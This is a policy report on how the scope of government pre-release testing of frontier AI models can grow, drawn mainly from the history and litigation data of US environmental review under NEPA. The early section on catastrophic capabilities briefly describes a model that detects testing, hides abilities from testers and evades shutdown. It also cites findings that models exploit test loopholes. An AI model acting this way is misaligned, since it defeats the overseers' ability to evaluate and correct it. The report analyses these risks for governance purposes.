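# Mission creep in pre-release reviews of frontier AI models: the evidence from environmental review and from AI rules so far

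## What a pre-release review examines and how its scope can grow

In a pre-release review, a government examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or has it examined, before the developer makes it widely available. Governments aim these reviews at frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. In the United States, the main testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

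CAISI's testing concentrates on national security, but governments also face pressure to examine child safety, discrimination, jobs or political neutrality before a model's release. This is a dispute about the scope of a review, meaning the harms and goals it must consider.

### What developers hand over and what testers measure

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The safeguards on commercial models, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, can hide what a model is able to do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government may take part.

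The testers look for catastrophic capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass death or very large damage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives a biological example, an assistant that can design a new pathogen able to cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and can order its manufacture without human help. A cyber example would be a model that finds unknown flaws in the software of hospitals or power companies and writes the code to exploit them. Parts of that ability already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An example of loss of control would be a model that detects that it is in a test, conceals an ability from the testers, and after release evades its developer's attempts to correct it or shut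 it down.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that testers ask which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. They wanted dangerous capabilities measured against a baseline. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, testers would measure how much easier the model makes it to build one.

Even a review limited to catastrophic risks is hard to do well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. The report also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

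### What can follow a result

The mildest consequence of a review is advice, and CAISI's agreements provide for sharing information with developers and for "voluntary product improvements". A government could also attach conditions. Anderljung and colleagues suggested identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular use) and, where the tests are inconclusive, close monitoring for perhaps 12 months. If the tests reveal a severe risk that nobody can reduce with enough confidence, they thought the developer should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

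Delaying a release is a step between attaching conditions to it and refusing it, and this has already happened. At the US government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026, and the government cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a review which is voluntary on paper becomes de facto licensing once developers cannot in practice release a model without passing it. It drew on that episode and on the export controls that the Commerce Department had put on two Anthropic models two weeks earlier.

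Blocking power is the legal or practical power to delay, restrict or stop a release based on a review. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should have it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares their proposals, which appeared eight days apart. OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block a release, while Anthropic's, which is based on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

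### Harms examined, models covered, power carried

People arguing about AI review often conflate the harms it examines, the models it covers and the power its result has. Here, "scope" means only the harms and goals a review considers.

Ball (2025) and a co-author describe an older debate over whether the law should regulate AI models at all, or only their uses. A law that regulates models needs a way to identify which ones it covers, and one possible criterion is the amount of computing power used in training. The policy site Tech Policy Press, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls this "a screen, not a definition of risk", since a developer can structure training to stay under the threshold, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with little extra computing. A government can also choose not to disclose its criteria. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted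 in October that the US administration had still not published its framework, which left it unclear which models the framework covers.

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron. The law requires a government office to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The office tests whether the model can help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and whether it can escape human control. The office then sends the company a letter of advice.

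- If the legislature adds a test of how Heron responds to children who mention self-harm, the scope widens. The office examines one more harm, in the same models, and still sends only a letter.
- If the legislature halves the computing threshold instead, coverage widens. The office must now test Heron's smaller sibling too, for the same dangers as before.
- If the legislature lets the office hold Heron back for 90 days, the office gains blocking power. The harms and the models stay as they were.

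A change in one of these can still raise the stakes of another. If a review can block a release, adding child safety to it gives people who care about child safety a way to stop the release. They then have far more reason to fight for its inclusion than if the review only gave advice, and the developer has more reason to resist. Some designs also make the models covered depend on the harms reviewed. Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model by the dangerous capabilities it could have, and under such a definition a longer list of dangers brings in more models.

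### What a wide scope could contain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers four topics: scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery; manipulation of opinion; cyberattacks; and biological and chemical weapons. The two malfunctions are unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control. The two systemic risks, which arise from wide use across society, are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to make their own informed choices. A review limited to catastrophic capabilities covers three of these eight topics: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

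Some of the other five would be easier to add than others. A tester can ask a model for a fraudulent letter or a sexual image of a real person and count the refusals, and can also count invented facts. Effects on jobs are harder to test because they depend on what thousands of employers do with many models over several years. The evidence in early 2026 showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. An office reviewing one unreleased model could do little more than forecast its effect on jobs.

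The scope can also extend beyond these eight topics. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as well. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks that emerge at the frontier, and said that it aimed to complement other assessments of the broader concerns, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. The people in charge of a review's scope can therefore narrow it as well as expand it, by making a choice and announcing it.

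### Dilution and omission

Dilution is the loss of attention, staff or time for a review's original purpose because new goals were added. Few people can judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work in a laboratory. The US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. Each added goal leaves less of that time for the original purpose. The new goals may also get more than their share of attention, since many of the proposed additions concern harms that already have victims, campaigners and press coverage, while a catastrophe has no victims until it happens. An office that responds to complaints could shift its effort towards the harms that produce them, while still issuing results on bioweapons that look as solid as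 before. Anderljung and colleagues similarly warned that shallow testing gives false assurance.

The opposite worry is that a review will fail to consider a serious harm because it lies outside the review's scope. A pre-release review may be a government's only chance to examine a model before very large numbers of people depend on it. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, at least 700 million people a week were using the leading systems. AI companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed patterns of increased loneliness. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets that have already been recorded, drawing on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident monitor, with records to the end of August 2026. A model could pass every test for catastrophe and still cause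 such harms on a large scale while appearing to have the government's approval.

Incident records can't show which worry should weigh more, because they cover only what has happened, and the case for a narrow review rests on events that are rare and enormous. The same document cites an April 2026 warning from an international group of experts that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. A harm left out of a pre-release review can still be regulated in other ways. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that their scheme would miss many harms, and wanted it to be one part of a broader set of policies. The effect of a narrow review therefore depends heavily on whether those other policies exist. Leaving out fraud, for example, does little harm only where the police and consumer agencies deal with it well.

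The dilution argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that staff, money and time are fixed. Child-safety specialists and pathogen specialists are mostly different people, and a government can hire both.

### Mission creep and the routes of growth

A wider scope is therefore not in itself mission creep. Roehr, in *Institutional Review Boards in Crisis*, used the term when the boards that protect patients in clinical trials were given more duties without more funds or any acknowledgement of the extra burden. In AI review, mission creep is growth of scope beyond the original purpose without a new decision that the growth is worth the added money and time. If a legislature debates child safety, votes to have the office test Heron for it, pays for twenty more testers and allows them another two weeks, it has expanded the review deliberately, though perhaps unwisely. If it instead inserts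 the same goal in one line of a long bill, with no money, that is mission creep, because it has adopted the goal without deciding whether the extra testing is worth the money and time.

Scope can grow through an agency's own initiative, through executive discretion, through bargaining between lawmakers and through court rulings.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described how an agency could widen its own scope. If an expert regulator keeps the official list of dangerous capabilities, it can update the list as the technology changes, but it may also define danger more and more broadly, which they called "regulatory creep". They proposed that the legislature name the factors the regulator must consider, such as the likely scale and probability of the harm a model would add, though they conceded that such estimates would be very difficult and contentious. Outside pressure can also widen a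 review's scope, even when the agency has no ambition to expand. *Mission Creep*, an article about a white paper on research ethics boards, quotes a contributor who remembered universities "running scared" as federal authorities shut places down, while the boards stretched their rules over more and more kinds of scholarship. Roehr also traced the pressure to sources outside the boards. An AI testing office would face similar pressure the first time a model it had passed caused a scandal.

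The executive branch can widen a review's scope without a new law. NIST reports that CAISI has already renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. When a release depends on officials' goodwill, they can also make demands that appear in no published rule. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, fears secret instructions about what models may say, and points to an earlier executive order against "woke AI". It says such instructions are easy to imagine but cites no case of them.

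Lawmakers widen a review's scope when a bill's sponsor needs votes and colleagues ask in return that it cover their own concerns. Discrimination is an obvious concern to add. Colorado has passed a law that requires developers and businesses to assess whether their AI systems could disadvantage protected groups, and several other states have considered versions of it. These laws place the duty on companies rather than creating a government review, but they show there is demand for assessing discrimination. Ball criticised them in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*. Ball grants that an assessment makes some sense for a bank whose software only predicts who will repay a loan, because lending records reflect past discrimination. But a general-purpose model has no such fixed use. A dentist who tries one out on paperwork may end up with a new pricing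 system, a purpose the dentist could not have described in advance. A pre-release review that covered discrimination would face the same difficulty, and its testers would know even less about who will use the model and for what.

Courts can expand a review's scope when a statute describes its subject in broad words. Someone sues because the agency ignored a particular effect, a judge agrees that the words include it, and the agency has to consider that effect in every later case. Courts have little opportunity to do this to the American AI review at present, because the June 2026 order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A statute could change that, and the effect on the review's scope would depend largely on who may sue. A developer who challenges a restriction is usually trying to limit the review, while an outside group that complains of an omission is trying to extend it.

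The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Environmental review became the standard warning about reviews that grow because these studies take three years on average for certain projects. A contributor to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, argues that such studies use up money and expertise that could have gone into building the housing and green infrastructure under study, and that AI rules risk the same result.

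## How US environmental review grew from a short provision of law

The legal duty behind those studies takes up fewer than 100 words. Section 102(2)(C) of NEPA applies to proposals for legislation and to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Granting a permit to a private project can count as such an action, as can building something with federal money. For each one, the responsible official must write a "detailed statement". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, gives the original wording in ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*. The statement had to cover:

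- the environmental impact of the action
- any harm that the agency could not avoid if the action went ahead
- alternatives to the action
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity
- any resources that the action would commit irreversibly.

Congress left almost everything else open. It did not define "major", "significantly" or "detailed", and it set no page limit or deadline. It gave no official the power to refuse a project because the statement predicted serious environmental harm. It also did not mention lawsuits, so courts generally hear NEPA cases under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on how agencies must act (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*). Judges therefore had to decide what counted as a sufficient statement.

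### The Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, was the first agency to learn this the hard way. Before NEPA it had examined the plants for radiation hazards and little else, which makes it the closest parallel in this history to an AI testing office that looks only for catastrophic capabilities. Reactors also shed much of their heat into cooling water, which can be warm enough to harm fish when it returns to a river or bay. New Hampshire had objected to this at a plant on the Connecticut River, but in 1969 a federal appeals court agreed with the commission that it had no authority to consider the problem.

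NEPA took effect on 1 January 1970, and the commission needed eleven months to write final rules for complying with it. Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, challenged four features of those rules:

- The boards that held licensing hearings could ignore non-radiological effects unless someone at the hearing raised them.
- Nobody could raise them at all in a hearing announced before 4 March 1971, fourteen months after the Act took effect.
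- If another agency certified that a plant met its own standards, for instance on water quality, the board could not weigh that effect for itself.
- Where a plant already had its construction permit, the commission would put off environmental review until the operating licence, by which time the plant would be standing.

On 23 July 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down all four challenged provisions in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Judge J. Skelly Wright predicted "a flood of new litigation" over the environment. He held that the commission could not sit back "like an umpire" and wait for others to argue, but had to look for environmental harm on its own initiative at every stage.

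The commission's best argument for the third rule was that a water agency knows more about warm water than a nuclear regulator does, so the regulator should not have to repeat the work. Wright answered that NEPA requires agencies to weigh each project's benefits against its environmental harm. A certificate shows only that a plant meets a minimum standard, not whether the electricity is worth the damage still permitted, and no other agency had the job of making that comparison. Congress accepted only part of this reasoning. In the Clean Water Act of 1972, it stopped agencies from using NEPA to second-guess the discharge limits that water regulators had set.

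The commission did not appeal. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) reported that it now had to study the "conventional" effects of every plant it licensed, and it drew on its national laboratories to help write the statements. It stopped licensing nuclear plants for eighteen months while it changed its rules, according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The statement for Calvert Cliffs found no major adverse effect, and the first reactor received its licence in 1974. The wider review produced a better record, and the plant was still approved. The pause in licensing is real evidence that adding goals to a narrow review in a hurry can delay decisions, but it is weaker evidence of dilution, because it does not show that anyone examined radiation less carefully.

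Lawyers immediately recognized that the ruling had implications beyond nuclear power. The commentary *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) concluded that the ruling implicitly put every other federal agency on notice.

### The hard look, alternatives and distant effects

Over the following years the courts settled on the test that an agency must take a "hard look" at the environmental consequences of its proposals, a phrase the Supreme Court adopted in 1976 in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*. A judge applying the test reads the agency's record to see whether the agency identified the important effects, used defensible data, answered serious objections and explained its conclusion. The judge does not decide whether the project is a good idea, so an agency that has done all this may approve a harmful project, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 in a case about a ski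 resort in Washington State.

NEPA gives a review no power to block a project, but a judge who found a gap in the environmental impact statement could cancel the project's approval until the agency filled it. Opponents who could not have stopped a project on its merits could therefore stop it over a missing analysis.

The duty to study alternatives expanded early. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit ruled on the environmental impact statement for a sale of offshore oil leases near Louisiana. It found that the Interior Department had not properly discussed ending import quotas as another way to get the oil. Interior could not end the quotas, which were a matter for the president and Congress, but the court required the discussion because those who read the statement could act on it. The court also said that a "rule of reason" applied, so agencies did not have to examine remote or speculative options.

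Regulation widened the range of effects that reviews covered. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office created by NEPA, issued rules that bound all agencies and distinguished three kinds of effect. If the government pays for a motorway junction, the loss of the wetland under the concrete is a direct effect. A shopping centre that opens beside the junction five years later is an indirect effect. If nine other projects have already filled wetlands on the same river, the loss of this tenth wetland is part of a cumulative effect, even though the junction alone would do little damage.

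Climate change fitted easily into these categories, since every source of greenhouse gas is small compared with the total. In 2003 an appeals court sent back the approval of a railway to Wyoming's coal fields because the railway regulator, the Surface Transportation Board, had not examined the pollution from burning the extra coal. In 2008 another court rejected a short study of fuel-economy standards for light trucks, partly because of how it treated the cumulative effect on the climate. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2017 that federal energy regulators should have estimated emissions from the Florida power plants that new gas pipelines would supply, or explained why they could not. The regulators produced an estimate and approved the pipelines again.

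Requiring the commission to study the warm water at Calvert Cliffs was surely not mission creep. Congress had told agencies to study "the environmental impact" of their actions, and hot discharge from a plant is part of its impact. The court made the commission do what Congress had already decided. The case for calling a review mission creep grows stronger as the effects it covers get further from the project. Congress never voted on whether a railway regulator should study the smoke from a power station several states away, and it did not give the regulator staff or time to do so.

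### Why agencies wrote longer documents

An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to write too much. Suppose a chapter on a rare bat would take a month to write, and leaving it out creates a 5% chance that a court will cancel the project's approval and delay the project by two years. The expected delay from leaving it out is 5% of 24 months, or 1.2 months, so it makes sense to write the chapter even though the bat will probably never come up in court. The same reasoning applies to each similar objection, and if there are twenty of them and the staff take them in turn, the study takes twenty months longer. The agency would also bear the embarrassment of losing in court, while much of the harm from a longer study falls on the project's sponsor and the people who would have used the project.

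Critics of NEPA have long described this pattern. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, complained of lawsuits over "the most minor omissions" in statements that often run to thousands of pages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made the same point in his 2025 opinion for the Supreme Court, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. He wrote that a "legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak", and that court rulings had led "litigation-averse agencies" to prepare ever longer statements.

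The council's 1978 rules said a statement should normally run to fewer than 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex proposal. Agencies routinely exceeded both figures, since no court was likely to cancel an approval because the statement was too long.

### The three levels of review

Most federal actions never need a full statement. Agencies sort them into three levels.

- **Categorical exclusion.** An agency lists types of action that normally have no significant effect, such as repairing a building or resurfacing a road. For an action on the list, staff check that nothing unusual applies and do no further study.
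- **Environmental assessment.** When the significance of the effects is uncertain, the agency writes a shorter study. It ends either in a "finding of no significant impact", which completes the review, or in a decision to prepare a full statement.
- **Environmental impact statement.** For significant effects the agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, answers them in a final version, and then records its decision.

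The sorting reserves the most expensive study for the most serious cases. It also gives agencies a useful incentive to reduce harm, because they can avoid a full statement by changing a project until its effects are no longer significant, for example by moving a road away from a stream. These improvements may go unnoticed, since the only signs of them are a short assessment and the altered project. But opponents can also sue over an agency's decision to stop at an assessment, as they did with the truck standards, so assessments came under the same pressure to grow.

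### What the wider review brought in

The Trans-Alaska pipeline is one of the clearest cases of a project that improved during its review. In 1969 oil companies proposed to bury nearly all of an 800-mile pipeline from the Arctic coast to the port of Valdez. Much of the ground was permafrost, soil that stays frozen all year. The hot oil could thaw it, and the pipe could then sag and break. Conservation groups sued in 1970, partly under NEPA, and a judge halted the project. While the Interior Department prepared its statement, engineers reworked the design, and the builders raised about 420 miles of the line above the ground on supports.

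NEPA deserves only part of the credit. Government geologists had independently warned about the permafrost, and the lawsuit also relied on an older law about the width of pipeline routes. But the review kept construction from starting before the engineers had a workable design. After Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 49–49 tie in the Senate in July 1973, Congress ended the dispute by declaring the review sufficient and barring further NEPA challenges. Even in the Act's first years, lawmakers were willing to cut a review short for a project they wanted badly enough.

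A second case comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In the late 1990s the Energy Department was preparing an impact statement for the whole laboratory, and people commenting on the draft pointed out the risk of wildfire. The department added an analysis of a major fire to the final statement in 1999, and the laboratory thinned the trees near buildings that held tritium and radioactive waste. In May 2000 the Cerro Grande fire burned roughly 7,500 acres of laboratory land but did not breach those buildings. Here a broad review that was open to outsiders helped the laboratory prepare for a catastrophe, contrary to the dilution argument, which treats each added subject as a distraction from such dangers.

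It is hard to establish how often this happens, because people who wanted to defend NEPA went looking for its successes, and nobody can rerun a project without its review to see what would have changed. The opposite happened with the Florida pipelines, where the agency wrote more but made the same decision. In the good cases, the information arrived early enough for a practical remedy, while engineers could still alter the design or workers could still cut down the trees.

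### The narrowing since 2023

Congress first rewrote the core provision in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, a law to raise the limit on federal debt. A full statement may now run to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex, and an assessment to 75. Agencies have two years to finish a statement and one year to finish an assessment. They can extend these deadlines, but a project's sponsor can go to court if an agency misses one. The page limits exclude citations and appendices, so an agency worried about leaving something out can put it in an appendix.

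The 2023 law also narrowed the scope of review. It replaced "the environmental impact of the proposed action" with "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Agencies must now consider a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. The Interior Department would have had a much stronger case in 1972 under that wording. But the law widened the scope in one respect by requiring agencies to consider the environmental harm of not going ahead. For a wind farm, that could include the pollution from the fossil-fuel plants it would have replaced.

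The executive branch made its largest cut in 2025. President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the council had based its binding rules, and the council withdrew the rules, effective that April, including the government-wide definitions of indirect and cumulative effects. The first Trump administration had deleted those definitions in 2020 and the Biden administration had restored them in 2022, so the official scope of review changed three times in about five years without a vote in Congress on the definitions. Each agency now follows its own procedures.

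The Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* a few weeks later, on 29 May 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). The D.C. Circuit cancelled the board's approval, in part because the board had not fully analysed the drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil at the other end. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0.

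On scope, the Court relied on the words "proposed action". The board had to study the railway, but not oil wells and refineries that were separate from it in time and place, even if they were foreseeable. An effect of the railway still counts if it occurs far away, such as run-off from the construction site that harms fish many miles downstream. Three of the eight justices preferred a narrower reason. They said the board had no power to reject a railway because of what customers would ship on it, so a study of the oil would not have helped it decide. This followed the Court's 2004 ruling that agencies need not analyse effects they have no authority to prevent.

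The Court told judges to give agencies substantial leeway over which effects to study and in how much detail, as long as their choices are reasonable. It added that a flaw in a statement does not always justify cancelling the approval. This weakens the remedy that had made it possible to block projects through a requirement to write statements. Agencies have begun to respond. Waters reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cited the ruling when it changed one of its requirements for environmental analysis.

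By October 2026, the law professor Dan Farber thought the previous three years had dramatically weakened NEPA, and he found it remarkable that reformers still wanted more (*What's Left of NEPA?*, Legal Planet, 2026). Within weeks, reformers got further changes through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it on 3 December. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), the NEPA changes took effect at signing, and agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

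Most of the attention has gone to the courts. Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over a review, down from up to six years. They must have raised the issue themselves during the public comment period and must allege direct harm. If they win, the judge can send the review back for correction but cannot cancel the approval, so the project may continue in the meantime.

As introduced in September, the bill also directed agencies to consider only effects with a reasonably close causal link to the project, and to leave out those that are speculative, separate in time or place, or connected to other projects (Waters 2026, *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*). This goes further than *Seven County*, in which the Court let agencies decide not to study the distant refinery. The bill's wording would stop an agency from studying it even if its staff thought the refinery mattered.

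The law divided environmentalists. C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy partner of a climate think tank, supported it, arguing that quicker approvals would bring more clean energy, lower electricity prices and lower carbon emissions. It also acknowledged that seventeen state attorneys general had raised "hard questions" about the bill, including its changes to court review. Sankar (2026), writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice, argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that NEPA would be almost impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies.

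Bookbinder (2026), a lawyer who opposed the bill, expected agencies to put "absolutely minimal effort" into their reviews if courts could no longer cancel approvals. An agency that left out the chapter on the bat would no longer risk a two-year delay. At worst, it would have to do some extra work while the project went ahead, so it would have reason to leave the chapter out. Bookbinder also conceded that the bill would change less than it seemed to, because judges had already become reluctant to cancel approvals. They understood that the agency would probably correct its document and reach the same decision again.

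## What the records show about lawsuits and delay in environmental review

For decades people argued about lawsuits and delay under NEPA with very little data. The Government Accountability Office's *Little Information Exists on NEPA Analyses* (2014) found that government-wide figures on the number and type of most reviews were not readily available. Researchers have since filled some of the gaps, though the lawsuit rates they report differ widely because the studies count different things. One study found that opponents go to court over about one NEPA decision in 450, and another that they sue over more than a quarter of large infrastructure projects.

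### How few actions need a full statement

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited an estimate that about 95% of reviews are categorical exclusions, fewer than 5% are environmental assessments and fewer than 1% are full environmental impact statements. The shares differ between agencies. The Forest Service put full statements at 2% of its reviews. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) reports that they made up only 67 of the 15,439 reviews posted online from 2015 to 2018 at the Bureau of Land Management, another large federal landowner.

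*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) shows a similar pattern for energy. It analysed more than 120,000 NEPA documents, most of them from 2000 to 2025. Of roughly 32,000 reviews of energy actions, 91% were categorical exclusions. Larger solar projects were more likely than small ones to get a closer study, as intended. But many exclusions cover administrative tasks or research grants, and one large transmission line can matter more than hundreds of excluded actions, so the 91% doesn't mean that nine-tenths of energy construction avoids detailed review.

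These shares limit the harm a broad scope can do, because a long list of topics adds little work to an action that an agency excludes from study. The extra work falls mainly on the few projects that need an assessment or a full statement.

### The length and duration of full statements

Full statements were short at first. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 of them, most under 15 pages and only six over 85. The Council on Environmental Quality later measured 656 statements from 2013 to 2018 and found that the final versions averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports both counts.

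Part of this growth reflects a change in which projects get a statement. Agencies completed 1,776 statements in 1976 but fewer than 170 a year between 2010 and 2018, partly because they learned to design projects whose effects stayed below the "significant" threshold. The projects that still need a statement are probably larger and harder than the average project of the 1970s, but this is unlikely to explain all of a fortyfold increase.

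The 2023 page limits have had a modest effect so far. Zapatka and Landau found that the median length of environmental impact statements for energy projects fell from 260 pages to 212, counting every 500 words of the main text as a page. About 35% of the statements still exceeded 300 pages, the higher of the two limits. The count left out appendices, so it can't show whether agencies moved material there.

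The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) covered 1,276 statements. The mean time from the notice that opened a study to the agency's final decision was 4.5 years, and the median was 3.5. The mean is higher because a few studies took more than a decade.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) extended the sample to 1,903 statements and measured time to the final statement instead of to the decision. By that measure, the median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. The Council did not subtract time when work was paused, for instance because a sponsor changed the project, or try to identify the causes of delay.

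The fall in review times since 2019 is hard to explain if breadth is the main cause of delay. The government narrowed the official list of effects in 2020 but widened it again in 2022, and reviews still became more than a third faster over the period. The 2023 law did narrow the scope, but by the time it passed, agencies had already begun many of the statements they finished by 2024. Something other than scope must have produced much of the improvement. However, the figures cover only finished statements, so they exclude any study that is still unfinished after eight years.

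### How often opponents sue

Ruple and Race used surveys in which federal agencies reported their NEPA lawsuits to the Council each year from 2001 to 2013. Plaintiffs filed 1,499 suits over that period, about 115 a year, with the annual number falling from 138 to 96. Nobody counts all NEPA decisions, so Ruple and Race estimated them from the number of full statements and GAO's percentages. Their estimate of about 51,000 decisions a year gives the rate of one suit per 450 decisions. Another estimate they cite, around 145,000 reviews a year, gives a rate of about one in 1,250. Lawsuits are rare by either estimate, but the rate depends heavily on a guess about how many minor actions agencies approve.

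In the same article, the rate is much higher for full statements alone. About 16% of them ended in a court ruling on whether the statement was adequate, and between 2005 and 2013 judges found about 7% inadequate. These figures exclude suits settled or dropped before a ruling.

Bennon and Wilson looked only at large projects. They took 184 transport and 171 energy projects whose final statements appeared between 2010 and 2018, and searched legal databases for suits against each one, including suits that ended without a published opinion. Opponents had sued over 100 of the 355 projects, or 28%, and 89 of those cases included a NEPA claim. The rates varied widely by type of project:

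| Type of project | Projects in sample | Share with a lawsuit | Average length of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |

Some of these groups are small. With 13 wind projects, one more lawsuit would raise the rate by almost eight percentage points.

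The one-in-450 figure is useful for judging the total burden on agencies and courts. A company planning a solar farm on federal land can learn almost nothing from it about its own risk of being sued, because the figure mostly counts actions that nobody would think of challenging. Large projects are a better sample for questions about scope, because they are the ones that receive the broad study.

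### How the lawsuits end

Agencies usually win these lawsuits. In the 2001–2013 data, the government won 63% of cases that reached an outcome and lost 19%, and most of the rest were settled. Ruple and Race also counted a case as a government win if the plaintiff dropped it or a judge dismissed it on procedural grounds, so a "win" doesn't always mean a judge approved the agency's environmental study.

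The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants to limit NEPA litigation, has published two studies of it. The first, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, covered 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. The second, *The Procedural Hangover*, added trial courts and covered more than 1,400 cases. Judges found a flaw and ordered a remedy in 26% of the rulings, and the median project spent 19 months in court.

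The institute concluded that NEPA suits mostly cause delay without improving projects. Eric Biber, a law professor, disputed this in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*. He argued that a study of appeals alone undercounts lawsuits, because many cases end in the trial court, and overstates delay, because appealed cases last longest. The second study partly fixed these problems, but in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), Biber still objected that it covered only cases recorded in a legal database and had no count of the projects that opponents could have challenged but didn't.

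Biber's more basic objection is that win rates are weak evidence of whether suits have merit. Suppose an agency finds serious flaws in ten of its studies. It corrects six before publication because it expects a lawsuit, settles suits over the other four, and then wins nearly all the cases that reach a judge. A researcher who counts only rulings would conclude that the plaintiffs had weak complaints, even though the threat of a suit had improved ten studies. A high success rate for plaintiffs is equally weak evidence, because it could mean that they sue only when they are sure to win.

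Agencies also won most appeals in 2025, the year of the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, counts 32 appeals court decisions that year. Agencies won 22 outright and lost three, and most of the other seven were split. That is no better than their record in Breakthrough's study of appeals, but the count includes cases decided before *Seven County*. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) found that lower courts applying the decision deferred to agencies on nearly every part of the process.

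Projects in Breakthrough's larger sample typically faced their first challenge less than six months after approval. The new 150-day deadline for filing suit is therefore a smaller change than it sounds, although some slower plaintiffs will still miss it.

Breakthrough's leading example is the Smokey Project, a plan to thin trees and burn undergrowth on about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest in California to reduce wildfire risk. An environmental group sued in September 2013 over the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In February 2017 a judge agreed that the Forest Service had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat, and stopped the project until the agency supplied more analysis. The judge lifted the order in March 2018, and an appeals court sided with the agency in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's recorded history burned over the whole site before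 the project had properly begun.

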